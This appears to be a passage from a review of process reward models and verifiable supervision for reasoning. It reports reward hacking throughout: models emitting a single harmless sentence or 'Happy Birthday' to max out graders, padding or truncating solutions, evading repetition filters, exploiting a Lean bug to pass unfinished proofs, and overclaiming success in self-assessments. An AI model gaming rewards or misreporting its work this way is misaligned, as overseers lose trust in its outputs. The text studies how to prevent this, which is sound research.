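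Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, use a symbolic prover to label reasoning steps instead of guessing the labels from outcomes. They start with a chain of logical deductions that the prover has checked, insert an error at a known step, and have the prover confirm that the step doesn't follow from the ones before it. They then recompute the later steps to be consistent with the error. This gives exact labels, but only for reasoning that can be expressed in formal logic.

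### Why DeepSeek gave up on step graders

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1, released in January 2025, and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining the grader complicates the work. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. DeepSeek therefore limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred training steps for tasks without a reliable check.

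A step is hard to define, but in mathematics line breaks separate steps reasonably well. The claim about reward hacking is more serious, and later experiments have tested it.

### Reward without accuracy

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) first tested two open process reward models, from Skywork and Qwen, on edited solutions. Some edits changed only the wording, while others broke the reasoning, for example by inserting an unfounded assumption or pairing a solution with a different question. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

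| Edit | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both graders did well on rewording. Adding words, removing them or reordering a step also moved the average score by no more than 0.04. They did much worse on broken reasoning, and the Skywork grader's scores barely changed in response to unfounded assumptions. The averages probably overstate the problem a little, because many ProcessBench solutions are already flawed and a score near 0 can't fall much further. The paper is also inconsistent about the swapped questions. Its text describes the Skywork grader as reliable on them and the Qwen grader as mostly blind to them, but in its table the Qwen grader's average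 score falls more than the Skywork grader's.

Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, using a grader's score as the only reward. With a small Skywork grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4%. With the Qwen grader, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The two graders failed in opposite ways. With the Skywork grader, which estimates the chance of eventual success, the model wrote elaborate but incorrect mathematics. With the Qwen grader, which looks for the first error, it answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error.

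To find out what the Skywork grader had been rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME. The average score had been 0.246 before training and was 0.641 afterwards, but it dropped to 0.472 when the same mathematics appeared in different words. The share of the gain that came from style was therefore

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}\approx 43\%$$

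Rephrasing had hardly changed the scores in the earlier test, but that test used ordinary solutions and a larger Skywork grader. Here, training had pushed the model towards whatever phrasing the grader overrated. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but accuracy was still below 4%, so the model's reasoning can't have improved much.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve almost no AIME problems, so an outcome reward would also have had very little to reinforce. The experiment shows how far a grader's score can diverge from accuracy, but it doesn't establish how step rewards affect a model that can do the task.

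### Adding up the steps or taking the worst one

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained more capable models on easier problems and traced much of the trouble to how training combines the step scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and two math versions of Qwen2.5 on roughly 8,000 problems from MATH, using a grader that had learned from the human labels of Lightman and colleagues.

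The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues instead let the worst step decide. If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, $T$ the number of steps and $w$ the worst step, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_T) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

In this example, an attempt at the pens problem begins with two harmless remarks, followed by a mistake. The scores are invented, and a negative score means the step is probably wrong.

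| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let me see what the question asks. | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| I will work through it carefully. | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| 3 boxes of 12 pens make 26 pens. | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 26 − 20 = 6 pens remain. | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Summing rewards encourages a model to write more opening remarks and do less mathematics, and Cheng and colleagues observed this. Training with summed rewards collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, below the model's 39.5% before any training. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. It also needed only about 30% as many steps as outcome training to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark, probably because each solution provided more information.

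Scoring a solution by its lowest step score removes the incentive to pad it, but also rewards shortening it, because every extra step could lower the minimum. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being sound, a ten-step solution is free of errors about 60% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-step solution. At training step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began answering with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this failure to the grader's design, which processes a solution from left to right and scores each step without information about whether another will follow. They saw the same failure in every run that relied only on step scores and concluded that it was inevitable.

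### Solutions that are valid but unfinished

Gadetsky and colleagues repeated these experiments with the worst-step rule and their two graders. To train the label-free grader, they inserted plus signs after the steps of a solution and a minus sign at a proposed first error, then measured the probability that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model assigned to those marks. The grader learned to place the first error where this probability was highest.

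Under the human-labelled grader, Qwen2.5-7B was producing empty or nearly empty responses by about round 30. Under the label-free grader, it did not fail until about round 100, when it began stopping after the first step of a solution. Asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$, it wrote that either $2n-7=3$ or $2n-7=-3$, and stopped. The grader gave this 0.99. Asked how many triangles with exactly two equal sides certain lengths could form, the model stated only the triangle inequality and scored 0.94.

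Each of these lines is a valid step, so even a perfect judge of validity would give it full marks. A better grader can catch elaborate nonsense, but the reward still wouldn't require the model to finish the problem. To fix that, the reward has to check the answer, or at least whether the solution is complete.

The type of failure seems to depend on the labels. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third grader by the same method as the human-labelled one, but on labels that the label-free grader had produced. The model stopped giving empty responses and instead learned to put its entire solution into one long step, which left the grader with only one step to grade. With the label-free grader alone, both mathematical Qwen models completed all 532 rounds without any sign of reward hacking. Reward hacking is therefore not inevitable in a run of that length, though nobody yet knows what makes this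 grader more robust.

All the models in these training runs had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the graders were about as small. The strongest models of late 2026 would make much better graders. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes graders that write a critique before giving a score, and Cheng and colleagues hope that such graders will recognise empty answers and endless repetition. When Chi and Wang tested general models on 100 of their logical arguments, GPT-4o found the first unsupported step in 16%, GPT-5 in 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%. Even Gemini 3.1's error rate of 17.5% leaves many mistakes for a model to exploit during training, and a stronger model will also be better at finding them.

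### Putting the answer back

A natural response to all these failures is to keep the answer check, which gives no credit to a model that outputs "Happy Birthday" or stops after a single line.

Cheng and colleagues tried this by giving their models step rewards on all the problems and an outcome reward on a tenth of them, about 800. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

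| Model | Before training | Answers only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combination scored highest every time, using a tenth of the reference answers. The five-point lead in the middle row is less impressive than it looks because it comes almost entirely from one competition set of 40 problems, on which the combined model solved nine more than the answers-only model. On the other four benchmarks, the two differ by less than one point on average. The other two models' gains are spread more evenly. Taking the best checkpoint also makes the steps-only runs look better than they were, because it ignores what happened to them later.

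Gadetsky and colleagues had less success with the same method. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not reliably delay reward hacking, and for the smallest model under the human-labelled grader, hacking began sooner. A simple example suggests why a tenth may be too little. Suppose the grader gives a one-line answer 0.98 and a full, correct solution 0.70 because one of its steps looks doubtful. With an outcome reward of 1 on every problem, the full solution scores 1.70, well above the one-line answer's 0.98. With the outcome reward on only a tenth of problems, the full solution averages 0.80 and falls below the one-line answer. The researchers suggest raising the proportion or changing the weights.

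The relative weight of the step and outcome rewards matters. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards and kept the outcome reward the same, training ran well until step 361 but had collapsed by step 365. The model had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check because they still ended in the right answer. Withholding the reward from repetitive solutions didn't help much, because the model found kinds of repetition that the filter missed.

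*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar problem in a different task, training a model to judge answers. The model received an outcome reward for the right verdict and a process reward for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, it repeated the same critique over and over, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

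It may be safer to make the process reward depend on whether the attempt succeeds. *LeTS* (2025), which studies models that search for information as they reason, uses fixed rules instead of a learned grader. One rule deals with redundant searches in successful attempts, and another gives credit for useful steps in failed ones. The FAPO penalty similarly applies only to solutions that reach the right answer. In both cases, a model can't raise its process score by giving up on the problem.

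Cheng and colleagues and Gadetsky and colleagues judged their trained models only by final answers. Step rewards, when constrained, evidently helped those models solve more problems. Unlike Uesato and colleagues in 2022, neither team used human raters to check whether a larger share of the correct solutions also had sound reasoning.

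## Rewards from rubrics and from checks against known facts

The step graders in the previous section applied the same general standard to every problem, and several models learned to meet it with empty or unfinished solutions. A grader should be harder to exploit if it has a rubric listing what a solution to the particular problem must contain, and harder still if it can check each claim against known facts.

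### A mark scheme for every problem

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point rubric for each of about 9,000 mathematics problems. They first discarded the problems where Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer. Their prompt includes a worked example of proving that the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4) form a square. A solution earns 1 point for stating which properties it will prove, 6 for proving them by calculation, and 3 for drawing the conclusion from them. Showing only that the four sides are equal does not earn the full 6, because a rhombus also has equal sides.

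Mang and colleagues required each rubric to accept any correct method. In the prompt, they banned vague terms such as "rigor" and "clear thinking" and asked for things a marker can observe, such as whether the solution states the distance formula correctly. They also aimed the criteria at the six types of flaw they had found in earlier solutions. For example, a rubric would require checking that $x$ is not 0 before dividing by it.

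Gemini was too expensive to mark every solution during training, so the researchers trained a cheaper grader. Gemini marked a collection of solutions against the rubrics, and Qwen3-4B learned to predict the marks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R=1-\frac{|s_{\text{predicted}}-s_{\text{Gemini}}|}{10}$$

This grader then supplied the reward for training another copy of Qwen3-4B over 200 rounds, with no separate reward for a correct final answer. A comparison copy was trained with the same settings on outcome rewards alone.

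The rubric grader was better than the alternatives at finding flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Its F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a Qwen3-4B judge given only a list of the six flaw types and 0.38 for an open process reward model. Of the solutions it gave 0 points, 98.2% were flawed, but so were 17.6% of those it gave full marks. Training against this grader would therefore sometimes give flawed reasoning the highest possible reward.

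### More sound solutions, and about as many flawed ones

Mang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini judged sound. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with outcome rewards solved 8 of the 30 problems (26.7%), and the model trained with rubric rewards solved about 19 (62.6%). The rubric-trained model also did better on the other three benchmarks, and when only answers were counted.

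The model also didn't collapse into empty replies, even though nothing checked its final answer. A rubric requires a complete solution, so a single valid opening line earns very little reward. However, one of Cheng and colleagues' models collapsed only at step 270, so a run of 200 rounds doesn't rule out a later failure.

The types of flaw changed as well. The table shows Gemini's counts among solutions with correct answers.

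| Type of flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the rise in the last row to longer, more complete solutions, which give the model more chances to make small mistakes. They illustrate this with the reflection problem described earlier, which the outcome-trained model got right by coincidence. The rubric-trained model worked out that one round sends $(x,y)$ to $(-x,\,-y+2)$ and that two rounds return any point to its starting position, which is enough to solve the problem. It then checked its answer by going through all six rounds and wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Both solutions are flawed positives, but only the rubric-trained model's method would still work if the number of rounds changed.

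This explanation is plausible, but the table omits flawed solutions that had received a perfect rubric score from Gemini. Mang and colleagues left them out because a rubric reward could not have corrected them. If training had taught the model to make mistakes that the rubrics miss, those mistakes would not appear in the counts.

Gemini also wrote the rubrics, marked the solutions that trained the grader, and judged the results. The rubric-trained model had therefore learned Gemini's criteria for a good solution before Gemini assessed it. The human annotators provide a more independent comparison. They judged about 660 solutions from each model, with these totals.

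| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 403 | 457 |
| Correct answers with sound reasoning | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed positives | 152 | 153 |
| Trace error rate | 37.7% | 33.5% |

The rubric-trained model produced 53 more sound solutions, which benefits anyone using it. But it produced as many flawed positives as before, and the four-point drop in the trace error rate could be due to chance. By the annotators' standard, the rubric reward improved the model's mathematics more clearly than it improved the reasoning behind its correct answers. Some of the remaining flaws may be less serious, as in the reflection problem.

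Gemini passed 8 of the outcome-trained model's 152 flawed positives but only 1 of the rubric-trained model's 153, so the annotators' verdicts give no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. Such errors matter with 1,024 attempts, because a single mistaken pass makes a problem count as solved. If a model reaches the right answer 20 times, always by flawed reasoning, a judge that misses 5% of flaws at random will pass at least one of those solutions 64% of the time. These errors would mostly have helped the outcome-trained model, so the real gap on the AIME may be larger than reported.

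Mang and colleagues also doubted that longer solutions were a way of gaming the grader, because longer responses were less likely to pass Gemini's check (a correlation of −0.24). This is weak evidence, since models write more on hard problems, where they are also wrong more often. A better test would add padding to a fixed solution and see whether its rubric score rises. The researchers also didn't test Gemini as a grader without rubrics, so part of the benefit may come from using a strong model as the grader.

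### Checking a chess analysis against an engine

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, removed the judge from the reward. They tested their method, verifiable process supervision, mainly on chess. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, can evaluate any position, so it provides reference values for much of what a model might write about a position.

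A program can't easily extract claims from free-form chess commentary, so Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 10,000 traces they had generated from a fixed template. Each trace covers three candidate moves. For each move, it lists what the move captures, whether it gives check, how play might continue, and the player's chance of winning. The trace ends with the chosen move. After this fine-tuning, simple pattern matching could find every claim in its expected place.

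During reinforcement learning, the program scored seven kinds of claim from 0 to 1. A statement about a capture or a check is either right or wrong. For win rates, the model gets full credit for an error $d$ of up to 0.1 percentage points, after which the score declines steadily to 0 at an error of 10 points:

$$r=1-\frac{d-0.1}{9.9}\qquad\text{for }0.1<d\le 10$$

If the model claims an 87% chance of winning and the engine's figure is 83%, the claim gets about 0.61. A missing claim gets 0. One of the seven scores measures consistency rather than chess, based on whether the model chose the move it had given the highest win rate.

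The full reward combined these scores with a small reward for the format and a larger one for the move:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{move}}+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{7}w_k r_k$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and change during training so that the kinds of claim with the lowest recent scores count most. The models learned to recognise checks within about 50 steps, and the weight on that kind of claim soon fell to its minimum of 0.05. Predicting the engine's best continuation stayed difficult, so its weight rose to 0.24.

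The table compares three stages of training on 1,000 new puzzles, for Qwen3-8B and a Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Win-rate error is on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.310 means the claims were off by 31 percentage points on average.

| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, template only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B, then outcome reward | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
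| Qwen3-8B, then outcome and claim rewards | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |
| Llama 8B, template only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.978 |
| Llama 8B, then outcome reward | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.312 |
| Llama 8B, then outcome and claim rewards | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.985 |

Outcome rewards more than doubled the share of puzzles in which the models found the best move, but the models' written analysis deteriorated. The Llama model contradicted its own win rates in more than two thirds of positions. Adding rewards for the claims in this analysis prevented the deterioration without reducing accuracy.

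The outcome-trained models did not necessarily become worse at judging positions. Kim and colleagues counted each missing win rate as an error of 100 points, and observed that these models often left win rates out or gave almost the same figure for every move. If the win rates that Qwen3-8B did state were off by 20 points on average, leaving out a little under a third of all win rates would produce the error of 0.452 in the table. Two smaller Qwen models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, had win-rate errors of about 1.0 and consistency of about 0 after outcome training, as would be expected if they had almost entirely stopped stating win rates, for which the reward gave no credit.

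Outcome training also produced false claims. In several printed examples, the outcome-trained model chose a move that gave check and wrote that there was a forced mate in ten when there was none. Its commentary on the other candidate moves was almost identical, with only the first move changed.

The claim rewards are much harder to raise through style than a judge's score, because Stockfish's figures don't depend on how the model phrases its analysis. The model can still game them somewhat, for instance by analysing one easy move several times, so Kim and colleagues counted only the first analysis of each move when they measured reasoning quality. A model could also earn the consistency reward by choosing its move first and then writing the highest win rate beside it.

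To test whether the models relied on their written analysis, the researchers altered the win rates in finished traces so that a different candidate move had the highest one. The model trained with claim rewards changed its final move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the outcome-trained model. Its choices therefore depended more on the win rates it had written, as the consistency reward encouraged. But this didn't help it find the best move more often, and its win rates were still off by 22 points on average. An accurate written analysis seems to have been largely unnecessary for choosing good moves in these puzzles.

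### Arithmetic, and a judge that liked thinking aloud

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. This time a program checked whether each calculation in the trace was correct and whether the final answer matched the answer reached in the trace.

| Training | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches trace |
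|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then outcome reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then outcome and claim rewards | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

As in chess, the claim rewards improved the trace and left accuracy almost unchanged. Outcome training made the arithmetic slightly better in this experiment, although Kim and colleagues describe it as making the arithmetic worse. It did lower the share of correct calculations, from 66.9% to 61.8%, in a second experiment with a version of the model with no previous training in step-by-step reasoning.

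Valid reasoning requires more than correct calculations, so a trace could pass every check in this experiment while solving the wrong problem. In the flawed solution to the pens problem, the program would flag 3 × 12 = 26 but not the misread handout, because 10 × 1 = 10 is correct arithmetic.

Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a judge model in place of the chess engine. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each trace for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and those ratings became the process reward. The trained model often wrote in an informal, thinking-aloud style. The researchers suspect that the judge rated self-questioning highly because it resembled careful thought, whether or not the claims were true.

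Two other judges then rated the results on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o's rating | Gemini 3 Flash's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only, no template | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Outcome reward and GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Template, then outcome and claim rewards | 3.42 | 3.50 |

Both judges rated the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader below the model that had received no process reward, a clear case of a model learning one grader's preferences. The engine-checked model's lead is harder to interpret, because the judges were told to reward specific evidence such as win rates, which the template includes in every trace. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model, and old by 2026. A stronger judge would probably catch more false claims, but only if it could analyse the chess position well enough.

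The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. In chess, the written analysis broke down later in training for bigger models. The win-rate error under outcome rewards passed 0.90 by step 80 for the 1.7B model, step 100 for the 4B model, and step 200 for the 8B model. The 8B figure of 0.452 in the main results must come from an earlier point in training or from another run. The trend suggests that size delays the problem, but three small models are too few to predict what would happen in the strongest models of late 2026. The claim checks also require a fixed template, which those models don't write to.

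### Logic puzzles with machine-checked proofs

Logical deduction suits automatic checking because a computer can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on puzzles in which the model uses given facts and rules to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

In one puzzle, the task is to decide whether Elian has bad taste. He appreciates culture, and two rules together imply that he is therefore experienced. If he is experienced, he cannot both lack refinement and be sophisticated. He is sophisticated, so he does not lack refinement. He either lacks refinement or has good taste, so he has good taste. He cannot have both good taste and bad taste, so the statement that he has bad taste is false.

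For training, AI tools translated each puzzle into Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every inference. The model then wrote three arguments, one for each possible verdict, before it gave an answer. The argument for "true" could include a Lean proof of the statement, and the argument for "false" could include a Lean proof of its negation, but the argument for "unknown" had no proof.

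Each argument received its own reward, based on whether its verdict was right, whether Lean accepted the proof, and whether the verdict agreed with both the proof and the final answer. If the model correctly judged a statement to be true but its proof failed, the argument for "true" would receive credit only for the verdict.

To the advantage that GRPO gives the whole response, Chen and colleagues added an adjustment for the argument to which each token belongs:

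$$A_{\text{token}}=A_{\text{whole response}}+\lambda\,A_{\text{argument}}$$

Training could therefore make a bad argument for "false" less likely even when the final answer was right, without affecting a good argument for "true" in the same response.

With the Lean translations, Qwen3-8B answered 90.00% of the test puzzles correctly before reinforcement learning. Training on answers and format raised this to 92.70%, and adding the rewards for separate arguments raised it to 93.67%. The second increase amounts to about 16 more correct answers in 1,700, which could be chance. Training with random numbers between 0 and 1 in place of the reward for the whole response still raised accuracy to 91.94%, so most of the improvement from training on answers and format didn't depend on what the reward measured.

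The argument rewards did affect the model, though. When the researchers swapped the adjustments between the arguments for "true" and "false", accuracy fell to 72.75%. Accuracy was 90.76% when they applied the correct adjustments to the whole response instead of the relevant argument.

The complete system reached 96.53%, and much of the final gain came from letting the model repair failed proofs at test time. The share of proofs that Lean accepted rose from 42.3% to 76.4% over the repair rounds. Chen and colleagues treat answer accuracy and accepted proofs as separate measures, but they compared their training methods only by accuracy, so their results don't show whether the argument rewards made the reasoning behind correct answers sounder.

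The paper states what its checks do not cover. Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't guarantee that the translation matches the original puzzle. If the model fails to prove either the statement or its negation, that doesn't establish that the answer is unknown, since both attempts may have been poor. Lean also checks only the formal proof, not each sentence of the ordinary-language argument, so a model could write a confused explanation next to a correct proof and still earn the full reward.

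*FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to evaluate written proofs, describes a related difficulty. If a written proof goes from $a$ to $b$ and then from $b$ to $c$, a strong automated prover may get from $a$ to $c$ by a different route, which does not show that either written step is valid. In the pens problem, a formal proof that 16 pens remain would not justify 3 × 12 = 26. To check the written reasoning, the system has to translate and test each step separately.

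### When the proof is the answer

If the task is to write a proof in Lean, the proof is the answer, so the model has no separate answer to reach by a shortcut, and checking the outcome also checks the reasoning. Lean's core program, called the kernel, rejects invalid inferences however persuasively they are worded. A model that remembered the proof from its training data would still have to supply every step.

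The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement expresses the intended question. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mismatches in five widely used Lean benchmarks. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, counting different versions separately, and got 4,833 warnings. Many of these were probably harmless, but in 398 cases the program could prove that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of the 398 came from one benchmark that had entered problem statements as axioms, which Lean takes as true without proof.

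Some mismatches come from Lean's conventions. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, the result never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement $(n-1)+1=n$, which is true in ordinary arithmetic, therefore fails in Lean at $n=0$, because 0 − 1 gives 0 and adding 1 gives 1. A translator who forgets this rule can turn a true theorem into an unprovable one.

Other mistakes make a problem too easy. A translation may ask for a proof of an inequality but leave out the harder question of when the two sides are equal. Or it may contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an error in the formal statement of Problem 124, one of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a correct but trivial proof of it.

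These defects can distort benchmark scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 provably defective problems, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Translations that make problems easier inflate scores.

A model can also exploit faults in the software around the kernel. In older versions of Lean, a bug in a proof-search command could make an unfinished proof appear complete. At least three of the proofs DeepSeek claimed for its DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model relied on that bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. They recommend strict checking during training as well as testing.

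Such loopholes are much easier to close than the gaps in a learned grader. A programmer can fix a bug once for all future proofs, and a mathematician can read a theorem's statement far more quickly than its proof. If the statement is right and the checking is strict, a proof can't reach a correct result through an invalid step. The main limitation is that people must first express the problem in a formal language, which they can't easily do for most questions outside mathematics and programming.

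### A trained grader for ordinary proofs

Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check directly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a grader for such proofs and then used it to reward a model that writes them. DeepSeek had earlier rejected learned graders for R1's reasoning tasks. The model was far larger than those in the other experiments here.

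A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a seriously flawed one scored 0. The grader learned to write a critique and then give a score. Its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the grader's.

The grader could still earn this reward through flawed reasoning, by correctly giving a bad proof a score of 0 but describing faults that weren't there. Shao and colleagues trained a second grader to judge whether the faults in a critique were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so inventing a fault reduced the first grader's reward.

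The average quality of the critiques, as judged by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But that grader's verdicts had been part of the training reward, so the rise alone may only mean that the model learned to write critiques the grader rates highly.

The model that wrote the proofs had a related problem. When Shao and colleagues asked it to assess its own work, it tended to claim success even when the grader could easily find faults. They therefore required a self-assessment after every proof and rewarded both parts:

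$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}}$$

The second term was high only if the model's score for its own proof was close to the grader's and its critique was accurate. The table shows the total reward in five cases, on the generous assumption that the critique always gets full marks for quality.

| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
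| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that has failed to prove a theorem does better by admitting it. Finding and repairing the fault before answering pays better still.

As the model improved, it wrote proofs whose mistakes were harder to spot, and the researchers retrained the grader on these proofs. At first, mathematicians labelled the new proofs with help from the grader's critiques. In the last two rounds, the system labelled them automatically by generating many critiques of each proof and having the second grader check any reported faults. If the second grader confirmed none of the faults, the proof counted as correct.

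Repetition works well against faults that the grader sometimes catches. If it catches a fault one time in ten, and its readings are independent, 64 readings will all miss the fault only about 0.1% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with a fault that the grader never detects, and retraining on the automatic labels would then train the grader to mark such proofs as correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

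For the hardest problems, the finished system kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the most promising for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked its highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks. When the system didn't fully solve a problem, it had usually identified the real faults in its proof.

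This is the best evidence so far that a model can train against a learned grader and still produce reasoning that experts accept. Mathematicians who had no part in the reward gave the model high marks, whereas Tiwari and colleagues saw reward rise to its maximum while accuracy fell to zero. Retraining the grader probably helped, because mistakes that one version missed could become training examples for the next. Mang and colleagues kept their rubric grader fixed throughout, which they list as a limitation.

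Shao and colleagues did not train the same model on final answers alone for comparison, so it is unclear how much the grader contributed. The competition results also relied on extensive search, which makes them a poor guide to how often a single attempt would be sound. The grader scored only the finished proof and self-assessment, not the reasoning the model wrote before them.

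## Whether imitating written reasoning removes reliance on shortcuts

The rewards in the last three sections depended on reasoning that the model wrote itself. The older method is to train the model to copy good reasoning. In the comparison by Uesato and colleagues, imitation led to fewer flawed traces than training on final answers. But both models were tested on the same kind of question they had trained on, where a shortcut still works. A shortcut can be detected only when a cue that used to match the right answer stops matching it, as happened with the signs of the hospital in the chest X-rays.

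The training objective gives some reason for doubt. For a question $x$, a trace with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ and an answer $a$, fine-tuning minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log p(t_k\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\;-\;\log p(a\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_T)$$

The sum trains the model to write the trace. Only the last term trains it to give the answer, which it can predict from both the question and the trace. If a cue in the question reveals the answer, the model can write the trace, take its answer from the cue, and do well on both the sum and the last term.

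### Explanations and telltale words

An early test, reported in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), used short explanations instead of long traces. Ross, Peters and Marasović trained more than 700 models, with 140 to 774 million parameters each. In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, a sentence saying that a couple are playing in the tide with their son contradicts one saying that the family is sitting down to dinner. The human-written explanation is that they can't do both at once. The other task was multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

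The training data for the first task contains many accidental cues. Sentence pairs containing "sleeping", "nobody" or "cat" are contradictions unusually often, and when the two sentences share most of their words, the second usually follows from the first. Ross and colleagues selected an easy set of test questions, where such cues point to the right answer, and a hard set, where they point to a wrong one. A model that relies less on the cues should have a smaller gap in accuracy between the two sets.

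With little training data, explanations helped four of the six models on the sentence task. BART-large, trained on 1,000 examples, scored 73.8% on the hard set without explanations and about two points more with them. The gap between the easy and hard sets shrank from 14.7 points to 12.7, but the easy set had only 76 questions, and the change is barely bigger than its standard error. When the researchers shuffled the explanations among the examples, accuracy on the hard set fell by 2.5 points instead, so the benefit probably came from their content.

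With more data, up to 100,000 examples, explanations made most of the models, but not BART-large, more dependent on the cues by at least some measures. On the everyday questions, explanations tended to hurt the smaller models when they had the full 7,598 examples, and generally helped the larger BART and GPT-2 models. Within each family, the larger model usually gained more or lost less. Explanations of why the right option was right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, even though they were longer.

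These models gave the answer before the explanation because earlier work had found that order more accurate. The explanation therefore couldn't influence the answer it came with. It could only affect the model's weights during training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the reasoning comes first.

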